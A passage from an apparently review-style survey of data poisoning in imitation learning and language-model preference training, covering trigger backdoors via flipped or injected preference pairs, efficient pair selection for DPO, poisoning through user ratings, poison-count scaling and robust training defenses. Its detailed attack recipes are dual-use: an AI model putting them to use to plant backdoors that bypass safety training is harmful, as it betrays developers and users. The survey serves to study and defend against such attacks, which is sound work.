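*!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) sets up a similar attack on a robot arm that learns to pick up a toy brick and put it on a marked square. The poisoned episodes pair a trigger word in the instruction with an action the attacker chose. The researchers add one or three of these episodes to 320 clean ones, so the poisoned episodes make up 0.3% or 0.9% of the data.

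Kalra and colleagues also tested how much the timing of the trigger matters, with a budget of 100 uses of the patch. Using the patch at random moments lowered the average score only from 833 to 795. Using it when the policy was almost certain of some action other than accelerating lowered the average to −4,732, with very large differences between runs. The noise patch, timed the same way, lowered the score from 858 to 577.

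## Learning when some demonstrators may be malicious

A learner can infer a task from a demonstration only by assuming something about the demonstrator. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that the demonstrator mostly does the task well. Some learners make the stronger assumption that the demonstrator is a teacher who chooses demonstrations to make the task clear. These learners get more information from each demonstration when the assumption holds, but a malicious demonstrator can also mislead them more.

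### Literal and pragmatic learners

Suppose a teacher has a red ball and a red cube, and the learner must work out whether the goal is "any red object" or "the red ball only". Both goals are equally likely beforehand. The teacher picks the ball.

A literal learner assumes that the teacher is simply doing the task. A teacher who wants any red object picks the ball half the time, and one who wants only the ball always picks it. If the two goals start out equally likely and the teacher picks the ball, Bayes' rule gives "ball only" a probability of 1/(1 + ½) = 2/3.

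A pragmatic learner assumes that the teacher chose an object to teach a literal learner. Picking the cube would have made a literal learner certain that the goal was "any red object", while picking the ball would leave that goal with a probability of 1/3. If the teacher picks each object in proportion to the probability that a literal learner would then give the true goal, a teacher who wants any red object picks the ball with probability (1/3)/(1/3 + 1) = 1/4. The ball is therefore stronger evidence for "ball only" to a pragmatic learner, and the probability of that goal rises to 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8.

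Learners that assume their teacher is helpful can learn faster when the assumption is true. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, trained simulated robot arms to arrange three blocks into 35 possible configurations. A pragmatic learner with a teacher trained to avoid ambiguity learned faster than a standard pair, especially from few demonstrations. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, proved a similar gain for learners that adjust numerical parameters. Their learner looks for parameters that would lead a helpful teacher to choose the given example over the others in the batch.

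Now suppose the goal is any red object and the teacher wants the learner to get it wrong. The teacher picks the ball, which is a valid demonstration. The literal learner gives the true goal a probability of 1/3, and the pragmatic learner gives it only 1/5.

Even without malice, the pragmatic assumption is the riskier one. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved a ranking for any task in which the demonstrator and the learner share the same payoff:

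1. a teaching demonstrator with a pragmatic learner
2. a teaching demonstrator with a literal learner
3. an ordinary demonstrator with a literal learner
4. an ordinary demonstrator with a pragmatic learner

Each pair does at least as well as the next. The first and last steps hold because each learner is the best possible one for the demonstrator it assumes. The middle step holds because teaching is defined to do at least as well with a literal learner as ordinary behaviour does.

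They then tested the models on data that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people crossing small grids. Each of three tile colours was either safe or lost the player points, and some participants knew that another person would learn from their path. Even when people were trying to teach, the literal learner was slightly better than the pragmatic one at inferring which colours lost points, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Only 70% of the people trying to teach behaved more like the teaching model than the ordinary one. In simulations, this mismatch reduced the pragmatic learner's accuracy to 90%, still higher than the literal learner's, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

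The proof doesn't extend to a malicious demonstrator, whose payoff is opposed to the learner's. It shows only that a literal learner is less exposed to one kind of mistake, not that it is safe.

### Trust as a quantity to estimate

A learner can also estimate the teacher's intentions instead of assuming them. Psychologists have modeled how children do this when they decide whom to believe while learning what things are called, a problem known as epistemic trust. *Parameterizing developmental changes in epistemic trust* (Eaves and Shafto, 2016) models a helpful informant as choosing an action in proportion to the probability that it will give the learner the right belief, and an unhelpful informant as choosing in proportion to 1 minus that probability.

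Suppose the red-ball teacher is helpful with probability t and otherwise unhelpful, but can show only objects that really fit the goal. An unhelpful teacher who wants any red object then always picks the ball, since the cube would give the goal away. The ball therefore appears with probability t/4 + (1 − t) = 1 − 0.75t if the goal is any red object, and with certainty if it is the ball only. After seeing the ball, the learner's probability for "ball only" is

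$$\frac{1}{2 - 0.75\,t}$$

At t = 1 this is 0.8, the same as for the pragmatic learner. At t = 2/3 it is 2/3, the same as for the literal learner. At t = 0 it is 1/2, and the ball carries no information.

The answer is different if an unhelpful teacher may also lie, by picking the cube when the goal is the ball only. The same rule then gives (1 + 3t)/5:

| Probability that the teacher is helpful | "Ball only", if unhelpful teachers cannot lie | "Ball only", if they can |
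|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

If a learner knows that a teacher is unhelpful and able to lie, it can learn as much from that teacher as from a helpful one by reversing the message. It learns nothing from a teacher who is equally likely to be helpful or unhelpful. An attacker therefore does better to mislead with true examples, or to lie only some of the time, than to lie consistently.

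The teacher's choice of the ball is also evidence about whether the teacher is helpful. A helpful teacher picks it 62.5% of the time, averaged over the two goals, and an unhelpful one who cannot lie always picks it, so a learner who was 60% confident that the teacher was helpful becomes 48% confident. *Epistemic trust* (Shafto, Eaves and colleagues, 2012) models children as making this kind of joint inference about the right answer, the informant's knowledge and the informant's intent.

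They fitted the model to four published experiments. In one, a puppet looked under two cups to find a candy, and the experimenter warned the child that the puppet was a big liar. Four-year-olds then chose the cup the puppet had not pointed to about 77% of the time, while three-year-olds kept believing the puppet. The four-year-olds' data fitted a prior probability of 0.6 that an informant is helpful. The three-year-olds' data fitted a prior of 0.9, weighted three times as heavily. If the informant certainly knows the answer, the model implies that one exposed lie lowers trust to 0.3 for four-year-olds but only to 0.68 for three-year-olds.

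An informant can exploit trust based on a track record by being honest only when someone can check. Under the same arithmetic, nine correct answers that the four-year-old can check raise the child's trust to 0.96, whether or not the informant is honest the rest of the time. Shafto and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers only an informant who always lies, although real deceivers sometimes tell the truth in order to deceive.

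Adults aren't reliably better at this, which matters for any scheme in which people vet demonstrations. In *Inferring the truth from deception* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2023), about 800 people guessed a hidden rectangle from clues, some of which came from a provider who could mislead but not lie. Among participants who had a misleading provider and no warning, 5% recognised the provider as unhelpful, and 3% did in a second experiment where people saw the true rectangle after every other round. Most people who had a warning recognised what kind of provider they had, but still treated the clues as helpful in the first experiment and as random in the second. *When a helpful bias is unhelpful* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2026) likewise found that people assumed helpful intent unless they received explicit feedback, and even then adjusted too little.

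### Taking the median instead of the average

Methods from robust statistics don't require a model of the attacker's intentions, only that most of the data is uncorrupted. The median-of-means method splits the data into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. For example, if 13 of 15 measurements are 10 and the other two are false values of 1,000, the plain average is 142. If the measurements are split into five groups of three, the false values can affect at most two groups, so the median of the group averages is still 10.

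Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, apply this to behavioural cloning. Ordinary cloning minimises the average of −log π(a|s), a loss that is large when the policy gives a recorded action a low probability. Their version computes that loss $\ell_j$ separately for each group j of records and solves

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\pi'}\ \operatorname{median}_j\big(\ell_j(\pi) - \ell_j(\pi')\big)$$

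so the winning policy is the one that no rival π′ beats by much on the median group. In practice, the algorithm regroups the records at random at every step, finds the median group and updates both policies on that group alone.

The attacker may replace any share ε of the state-action records with anything. Liu and colleagues require groups of at most 1/(3ε) records, so that no more than a third of the groups contain a false one. This allows groups of three at 10% corruption, but only groups of one at 20%. Their definition permits any ε below one half, but no group size satisfies the rule when ε is above one third.

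The guarantee assumes a finite set Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's policy $\pi_E$. With N records, and with probability at least 1 minus a constant times δ, the learned policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\hat\pi - \pi_E\big\|_{\mathrm{TV}}^2 = O\!\left(\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N} + \tau\right)$$

The left side is the squared difference between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states the expert visits. τ is the final value of the objective. The first part of τ is of order ε, and the second is the error from imperfect optimisation, which may be large because the problem is not convex.

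Liu and colleagues stress that the first term matches ordinary cloning on clean data. But the second term doesn't shrink with more data, and it matters more when the bound is converted into lost reward. The bound then becomes the square root of the whole expression, divided by (1 − γ)². For γ = 0.9 and 1% corruption, this comes to about 100 × √0.01 = 10, ignoring constants. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 10, so the bound guarantees nothing in that case.

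The method performed much better in experiments than the theory guarantees. On four simulated robots with 60,000 records, it came close to the expert's reward at every corruption level up to 20%, while ordinary cloning failed badly. With 15% corruption, ordinary cloning still failed when given up to 80,000 records. But the false records contained random or extreme actions at randomly chosen moments, which fit a good policy poorly, so the median excludes them. In the car-racing backdoor by Kalra and colleagues, every recorded action is the expert's own, so poisoned records would fit about as well as honest ones, and there is little reason to expect the median to remove them.

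A median also discards data from honest minorities. Suppose the robot on the lawn split the demonstrations into groups of three and took the median of the group averages, and 10% of honest people cross the grass. About 73% of the groups contain no crossing, so the median amount of grass is zero. If an attacker who always crosses then supplies a tenth of the data, 53% of the groups contain no crossing and the median stays at zero. The attack has no effect, but the learner also ignores the honest people who crossed and infers that nobody would ever step on the grass.

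### Weighting and discarding demonstrations

Another approach keeps the average but gives suspicious demonstrations less weight. Liu and colleagues compared their method with one that trains a policy, weights each record by the probability that the policy gives to its action, and repeats. They object that false records with a high weight in one round gain more influence in the next. If 60% of the records in a single state go left and 40% go right, the first policy goes left 60% of the time, the second 69%, the third 77%, and eventually the policy always goes left. The procedure is a slow majority vote in each state, so an attacker who supplies most of the records for a rare state determines what the policy does there.

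*Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021) gives each whole demonstration a weight between 0 and 1. The user specifies M, the minimum number of demonstrations that can be trusted, and the algorithm searches for the weights adding up to M that give the fitted policy the least entropy (randomness). The reasoning is that a false demonstration contradicts the others and so makes the combined behaviour look more random.

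On a five-by-five grid, the method gave zero weight to the adversarial demonstrations and equal weight to the two correct ones. Its policy was 83% accurate, compared with 100% when it received only correct demonstrations. On two standard control tasks, its performance stayed level as adversarial demonstrations were added, but fell to near random once they outnumbered the correct ones. It could identify random demonstrations even when they were the majority, because it measures randomness.

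The method favors agreement, though, and malicious demonstrators can agree. Suppose M is 2, three honest people take three different good routes from a junction, and two attackers take the same bad one. The attackers' pair has zero entropy and any honest pair has more, so the method chooses the attackers despite the honest majority.

Dasgupta (2023), in *Divide and Repair*, argues against discarding whole trajectories, because attackers often change only a few key moments. His method cuts each trajectory into equal parts, checks each part against a small set of demonstrations known to be clean, and trains a separate policy for each stage of the task. It uses two measures of similarity, one based on the clean policy's occupancy measure and the other on the Fréchet distance. To picture the Fréchet distance, imagine two travellers who each follow one of the paths being compared, without turning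 back, and adjust their speeds to keep the largest gap between them as small as possible. The distance is the size of that gap.

A classifier uses the two numbers to accept or reject each part of a demonstration. Dasgupta points out that neither number is enough alone, because an attacker can stay close to the clean path and slip in a few wrong actions, while an honest expert may take a better route that looks nothing like it. The method therefore keeps a rejected part if its reward is close to that of the clean one. In tests on a simulated moon landing, it identified the altered parts and kept them from degrading the learner. The exception for new routes needs a reward signal, which many systems that learn from demonstrations don't have.

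*Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, which also relies on a small vetted set, tested four kinds of contamination: reversed positive rewards, noisy states, shuffled next states and noisy actions. All four resemble equipment faults more than deliberate attacks by a demonstrator. The reversed rewards would not affect ordinary behavioral cloning, which ignores rewards.

Detecting malicious trajectories without a clean reference is harder, as the overlapping clusters in Alipanah's CliffWorld suggested. *TMT* (2026) looks for hidden triggers while a trained robot is running, including on tasks the detector has not seen. In one of the attacks it covers, a real robot is told to put a carrot in a pot. In the malicious demonstrations, there is an eggplant on the table, and the robot instead picks up a knife and moves it to the centre of the workspace. Checking while the robot runs helps because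 the trigger has to appear for the attack to work, but the robot may already have begun the malicious action by then.

### Why the data cannot settle who is honest

The argument behind the error floor for fixed datasets applies here too. Suppose 50 demonstrators go round the lawn and 50 cross it, and one group is malicious. The recordings are the same whichever group is malicious, so if taking the wrong route reduces the reward by 10, any learner loses at least 5 on average in one of the two cases.

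Comparisons have the same symmetry. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) learns a trust weight for each expert, which may be negative. If the weight multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula, reversing the sign of every reward and every weight leaves all the predicted answers unchanged. The data are therefore equally consistent with two opposite accounts of who is lying. With three reliable experts and one adversary, the standard version of the method settled on the correct account in only 16% to 39% of runs, while a stabilised version did so in all 200. It reversed the answers of a consistent adversary and largely ignored one who lied at random. However, the comparisons alone cannot show which account is correct without some prior reason to believe the three experts over the one.

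An honest majority breaks the tie, but it must be a majority of independent people. In Shafto and colleagues' model, the learner trusts a consensus because ignorant informants rarely agree by chance. With four possible labels, three guessers all choose the same one only 1 time in 16. This inference fails if the informants collude, and an attacker who can open many accounts on a crowdsourcing site can produce any consensus. Honest people must also agree with one another, as the example of the three good routes shows, and they must be the majority in each situation that matters, not only in the dataset as a whole.

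A trusted sample of demonstrations can help even when most demonstrators are malicious, but only in the situations it covers. If none of the vetted recordings has an eggplant on the table, the robot cannot learn from them to ignore one. An attacker who knows or can guess what the sample contains can demonstrate honestly in the situations it covers and mislead everywhere else.

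## Poisoned preference data in language-model training

Chatbot developers collect comparisons from many people they know little about, some of whom may want the chatbot to behave badly. Since 2023, researchers have poisoned preference data themselves and trained open-weight models on it to test how much harm such people could do. Some attacks worked with 0.3% of the data poisoned, while others needed 25%. Much of this difference comes from what the researchers measured, because corrupting a reward model takes far less poisoned data than changing the finished chatbot's behavior.

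### Who could corrupt the data

The most direct way to poison preference data is through the people paid to compare answers. In the public Anthropic dataset that many of these experiments use, a single annotator wrote each prompt and ranked the two answers to it. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) therefore assumes an attacker who controls both the prompt and the ranking. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker can only flip labels, for example by opening fake accounts on a crowdsourcing site or paying real annotators. The labels are hard to check because a preference has no correct answer. Wu and colleagues argue that even a drop of more than 10% in a reward model's accuracy need not look suspicious, because honest people often disagree.

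Comparisons are expensive to collect, so developers often use public datasets, and anyone who publishes or edits one can add poisoned pairs. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) poisoned two such datasets in *Best-of-Venom*, including one with 349,000 training pairs drawn from Reddit votes. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) considers a training service that reverses the labels on chosen topics before fitting the reward model, so even a customer with clean data would get a poisoned model.

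The public also supplies feedback when companies retrain chatbots on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker with only an ordinary user's access, who can choose the prompt and rate the answer but can't write it. User feedback can also cause trouble without an attacker. As an example, Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's April 2025 disclosure that GPT-4o had become sycophantic.

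### Early attacks on RLHF

Rando and Tramèr tried to plant a backdoor that would make a chatbot comply with harmful requests whenever a secret trigger appeared. Their dataset had about 42,500 comparisons in which annotators had picked the less harmful of two answers. Rando and Tramèr added the trigger to some of the prompts and reversed the labels of those pairs.

With 212 preference pairs (0.5%) corrupted, a reward model with 7 billion parameters scored the safer answer higher in 42.5% of test pairs when the trigger was present, down from 73%. With 5% of pairs corrupted, the figure was 28%. Accuracy without the trigger stayed at about 74%, so an ordinary test would not have detected the attack.

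The finished chatbot was much harder to change. Rando and Tramèr trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and the backdoor emerged only when they corrupted about 5% of the pairs (2,100). Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters needed the same share. An attack limited to one harmful topic worked at 3%, but the backdoor generalised poorly to other topics. Rando and Tramèr concluded that RLHF is surprisingly robust and that corrupting 5% of the data may be impractical for a real attacker.

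Baumgärtner and colleagues tried to make a chatbot mention a particular company or group in a good or bad light, without any trigger. They injected new pairs instead of flipping labels, adding 2,000 to a dataset of 44,000 (4.6%) and 3,500 to the Reddit dataset (1%). The poisoned reward models scored the planted kind of answer above the one annotators chose in 80% to 95% of test pairs, compared with 14% to 67% for clean models.

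They then trained the chatbot with Best-of-N, a simpler method than PPO. The chatbot writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the chatbot trains on the highest-scoring one. In most cases one round doubled how often the planted mentions appeared, and further rounds raised the rate again. Policy training amplified the poison here, although a rare behaviour can still be rare after its frequency doubles.

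Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, studied an attacker who can only flip existing labels. The attacker's goal was to make the chatbot's answers longer, which costs customers more when a provider charges by length. They flipped 5% of about 330,000 labels, favouring pairs with a large difference in length and a small difference in quality. The resulting chatbot wrote a longer answer than the clean one on 73% of prompts, and its answers averaged 86 tokens instead of 63.

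Flipping labels at random among the pairs in which the shorter answer had won made the chatbot write longer answers on only 57% of prompts, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. The random flips also raised the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 13.7%, compared with 9.9% for the selected flips. An attacker who selects labels carefully can therefore lengthen answers more often while leaving fewer signs of the attack.

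### How policy training can lose the poison

During policy training, the reward model scores only answers that the chatbot itself generates. A backdoor can reach the chatbot only if the trigger appears in the training prompts and the chatbot generates a harmful answer to a prompt containing it. The reward model must also score that answer above a refusal by enough to outweigh the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Even a badly corrupted reward model is therefore not enough for the attack to succeed.

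Suppose the starting model gives a harmful answer to one triggered prompt in 1,000. A single pass through 212 triggered prompts then has about a 19% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. If it produces none, training has none to reinforce, even if the reward model wrongly favors them. With 2,100 triggered prompts, the model would produce about two on average. If the starting model already gave harmful answers half the time, 212 prompts would yield about 106.

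Rando and Tramèr made the first step easy by assuming that developers reuse the poisoned prompts in policy training. They also included the poisoned answers in the initial fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers, though they note that their attack works without this. Baumgärtner and colleagues did the same, and found that training the reward model and the chatbot on separate data weakened the attack.

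In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the post-training stages of Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, both separately and in combination. Poisoning 90 (2%) of the 4,500 examples that taught the models to refuse harmful requests made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Clean PPO training then cut this rate to nearly zero. Poisoning only the preference comparisons, at rates of up to 5%, had almost no effect.

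Poisoning both the fine-tuning and the reward model worked in the larger models but not in the smallest. This fits the steps above, since the poisoned fine-tuning makes the chatbot write harmful answers and the poisoned reward model then rewards them. Sanderson and colleagues infer that clean alignment training deactivates a backdoor without removing it. They found no effect from poisoning the reward model alone, which is hard to reconcile with Rando and Tramèr's remark that poisoned fine-tuning is unnecessary. The two teams used different models and fine-tuning data, which may explain the difference.

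Sanderson and colleagues found that clean DPO training between the poisoned fine-tuning and PPO suppressed the backdoor enough that a poisoned reward model could no longer revive it. However, a backdoor planted during the DPO stage lasted into PPO when the reward model was also poisoned.

Wu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that poisoned preference labels can still affect a model's behavior after policy training. Flipping 0.3% of 30,000 labels, about 90, moved a response from the bottom of the reward model's ranking to the top. They then ran RLHF with one randomly chosen response as the target. The clean chatbot gave that response less than 1% of the time, while the poisoned chatbot gave it 93% of the time when 1% of labels were flipped and 99% of the time when 5% were flipped.

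This goal is much narrower than a backdoor for every harmful request, and the result comes from a single run. The dataset also contains many near-identical answers, so flipping a few labels can cover nearly all the answers that resemble the target. The same kind of attack was less reliable on simulated robots. With 10% of labels flipped, it succeeded about 90% of the time on one task and just over half the time on two others.

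Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses no reward model or human comparisons, and Sanderson and colleagues consider it essentially immune to preference poisoning. But an attacker can still corrupt the training problems. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned data in such a training set was enough to plant a trigger that bypasses a model's safety training.

### Direct preference optimisation

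DPO trains the chatbot directly on preference pairs, so a poisoned pair can make a harmful answer more likely relative to the other answer, even if the chatbot would never have written the harmful one itself.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tested this with a trigger attack on the dataset that Rando and Tramèr had used. When they poisoned random pairs, DPO needed 4% to 5%, about the same as PPO. They then trained a clean model first and poisoned the pairs on which it most strongly favoured the annotators' choice. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the resulting Llama 2 model's answers from 1 to 5:

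| Share of pairs poisoned | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |

Poisoning 0.5% of the preference pairs was as effective as poisoning a random 4% when the attacker chose the pairs whose reversed labels get the most weight in the DPO loss. However, the attacker needs a close copy of the victim model to find these pairs. The best pairs for Llama 2 barely overlapped with those for Mistral or Gemma, and Mistral and Gemma shared only 22% of their top 0.5%.

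Related work refines how attackers choose which preference pairs to poison. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* studies how to impose a target policy with the fewest label flips. *DPOison-VL* (2026) extends selection to models that handle images as well as text. It ranks candidate pairs by how much one training step on each would reduce the model's preference for the honest answer.

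Rando and Tramèr tried poisoning the pairs with the largest difference in harmfulness, but this did little to strengthen the attack. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages protect it from efficient attacks of this kind, but they did not test their own selected pairs on PPO.

Without a trigger, DPO was also hard to poison. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to poison 25% of the pairs even when they chose which ones to poison, and this had about the same effect as poisoning a random 50%. Honest comparisons don't cover prompts that contain a trigger, but an attacker who wants harmful answers everywhere has to outweigh honest annotators on the same kinds of question.

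They also tried to find the poisoned pairs by looking for outliers in the model's internal representations, gradients and losses, but none of these methods worked reliably. Removing the 10% of pairs with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the selected poison but missed most of the random poison.

The choice of victim model matters at least as much as the share of poisoned data. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) trained 22 models with DPO on data in which 3% of pairs were designed to make them mention a particular name when a trigger appeared. Averaged over four names, the rate of mentions rose by 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9b and by 82 in Qwen-1.5-14b. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. The attack raised mentions by 8 points in the smallest Qwen-2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and by 78 in the one with 14 billion. For one name, changing only the trigger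 changed the increase in Llama-3-8b from 5 to 97 points.

A second attack poisoned 5% of another dataset to make answers worse when the trigger appeared. It reduced helpfulness and instruction-following much more than honesty or truthfulness. In another experiment, a backdoor tied to the years 2024 and 2025 also worked for 2026 and 2027, which the poisoned data never mentioned. Searching the data for the exact trigger would therefore not reveal every input that activates the backdoor.

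Fu and colleagues also report that the logarithm of the mention rate rises linearly with the poisoned share, and conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model's behaviour substantially. Their equations, however, suggest that very small amounts have little effect. For Qwen-1.5-14b and the name "Tesla", assuming natural logarithms, each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the rate by about 4.7, so poisoning 0.1% of the data would raise it only from 0.06% to 0.07%. The equation also fails at 5%, the top of the tested range, where it puts the name in 140% of answers.

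DPO can fail to learn poisoned behavior for a different reason. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes models trained on preference data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned to make them volunteer negative opinions about AI. The attack succeeded only 30% of the time on a Pythia model and 7% on a Qwen model. The suggested reason is that DPO trains the model to rank one answer above another, not to write the preferred one. Suppose the poisoned answer starts with a probability of one in a million and its rival with one in a thousand. DPO can satisfy the reversed label by lowering the rival's probability to one in ten million, and the chatbot would then almost never write either.

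### Why theory can favour DPO

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika and colleagues prove bounds on how many comparisons an attacker must add to a dataset to impose a target policy. Their bounds leave room for DPO to be harder to poison than RLHF. This is compatible with the experiments, because the theory assumes that the second stage of RLHF finds the best policy for the fitted reward. In practice, PPO can miss a highly rewarded answer by never generating it, which helps protect it from poisoning. The theory excludes this obstacle, leaving only the difficulty of fitting the comparisons.

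DPO can need more poisoned data than RLHF to produce the same change in the model. Suppose each learner has one parameter, with a penalty of 5 times its square, and β, the strength of the pull towards the starting model, is 0.1. The attacker wants to multiply the odds of its answer by e⁵, or about 150. Under RLHF, this takes a reward gap of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which about 13 identical comparisons will produce. DPO fits the policy directly, so its parameter has to move by the full 5, and each comparison pushes it only a tenth as hard. It therefore needs about 1,300 comparisons.

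The theory also requires the attacker to bring the learner's whole policy close to a target, while the experiments count an attack as successful if one behaviour appears when a trigger is present. So DPO might be easier to backdoor but harder to control completely.

### Poisoning through ordinary users' ratings

Hillel and colleagues mainly tested KTO, a training method that learns from single good or bad ratings instead of comparisons between pairs of responses. They used the model Zephyr-7B-beta and poisoned 200 of 2,000 ratings. To find out how much the model could learn through KTO, they first inserted false statements about imaginary creatures directly into the data. The model then chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice tests.

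The attack was less effective when the attacker could only rate the model's own answers. The share of false choices rose from 5% to 51% with one version of the attack and to 65% with another. Each question had two options, so 51% is about the rate expected from guessing. The attack worked better with a false claim about financial markets, where the share rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a general-knowledge test hardly changed.

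The results were weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It wrote insecure code in 60% of solutions, but on the imaginary creatures and the false news it went back to its original answers. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model prefer something it already knows how to do is easier than teaching it a new fact.

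They also repeated the imaginary-creature test with DPO and call the effect comparable. But they report 11% in the multiple-choice test and 5% in open answers, far below the 51% to 65% for KTO, so their claim that the weakness is not specific to one training method has weak support.

### Does the share or the number matter?

A developer with a million comparisons needs to know whether an attack that worked with 212 poisoned pairs out of 42,500 would still need only 212, or about 5,000. The table gives approximate numbers for attacks that clearly worked:

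| Study | Learner and attack | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model, trigger | 0.5% | 212 |
| Rando and Tramèr | PPO, trigger | 5% | 2,100 |
| Wu and colleagues | RLHF, one target response | 1% | 300 |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO, trigger, selected pairs | 0.5% | 212 |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO, no trigger, selected pairs | 25% | 10,600 |
| Sanderson and colleagues | DPO, trigger, random pairs | 1.5% | 640 |
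| Hillel and colleagues | KTO, false news | 1% | 100 |

Most of these studies can't separate the effect of the share of poisoned data from the effect of the number of poisoned items, because they varied the amount of poison in a dataset of fixed size, so both rose together. Comparing shares can also mislead when datasets differ in size. Sanderson and colleagues treat poisoning 1.5% of the DPO pairs, which succeeded 92.8% of the time, as equal in budget to a split attack on 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the pairs, which succeeded every time. But the refusal set is much smaller, so the split attack used only about 450 poisoned items against 640. Splitting the poison is therefore even more efficient than their comparison suggests.

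Experiments on pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in every model, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The same pattern held in fine-tuning.

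Hillel and colleagues found a similar result for ratings. In the false-news test, 100 poisoned ratings mixed with 10,000 clean ones still produced a 73% success rate. They suggest that the poisoned ratings all push the model in the same direction, while honest ratings on other subjects push it in unrelated directions and so don't cancel the effect.

This reasoning should also apply to DPO when the attack uses a trigger or an obscure subject, because adding honest comparisons about other things doesn't counteract the poisoned pairs. It fails when honest people compare answers on the same subject. In public chatbot rankings, for example, every vote counts towards the same scores, and *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that the number of manipulated votes needed to move a model up grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset.

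For RLHF with PPO, weak evidence suggests that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts seen in training. Rando and Tramèr ran policy training twice over data with 3% poison, which exposed the chatbot to more triggered prompts than one pass at 5%. The backdoor worked but was weaker, which they attributed to the smaller share. But the second pass repeated the same prompts instead of adding new ones. A better test would keep the poisoned pairs fixed and add clean ones, as Souly and colleagues did for pretraining, and measure the effect on both the reward model and the policy trained with PPO.

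## Learning from comparisons when some are corrupted

A developer who suspects that some comparisons are false usually can't tell which ones. Several training methods try to limit the damage anyway. Each assumes a particular kind of corruption, from random errors at a known rate to flips chosen by an attacker with full knowledge of the data. A method designed for one kind can increase the damage from another.

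### Random errors at a known rate

The easiest case is one where every label has the same probability ε of being wrong, independently of the others, and the developer knows ε. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, designed a loss for it. Let z be the lead that the model gives to the recorded winner (the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss), and let ℓ(z) = −log σ(z) be the ordinary loss. Robust DPO uses

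$$\ell_{\text{robust}}(z) = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(z) - \epsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

When 30% of labels are flipped (ε = 0.3), the corrected loss is 1.75 times the ordinary loss minus 0.75 times the loss for the opposite label. Suppose ten annotators all preferred answer A to answer B, but three of the labels were reversed. The terms for B cancel, and the total is ten ordinary losses for A. Label smoothing, a common rule of thumb, adds the opposite-label loss instead of subtracting it, which makes the model less confident but doesn't cancel the errors.

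Chowdhury and colleagues proved a limit on how much worse the learned policy can be than the best one. In their tests, including one with Llama 2 7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, robust DPO did significantly better than both DPO and label smoothing.

The correction can backfire when the errors aren't random. Since ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, the robust loss equals ℓ(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε), which is the ordinary DPO loss plus a term that pushes with constant strength towards the answer the label favours. This push cancels the effect of random errors on average, but if an attacker reverses every label on one topic, it goes the wrong way there. At ε = 0.3, each flip shifts the gradient 2.5 times as far as in ordinary DPO.

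A newer approach weights comparisons by how reliable they seem. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 comparisons after flipping 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random. Judged by a reward model, its answers beat those of the same model trained by ordinary DPO on the clean labels 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% of the time, respectively. Undoing every flip would only match the clean-label model, for a win rate of 50%, so part of the gain must come from something else, perhaps from errors that were already in the dataset or from less overfitting.

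### A few comparisons that may be wrong in any way

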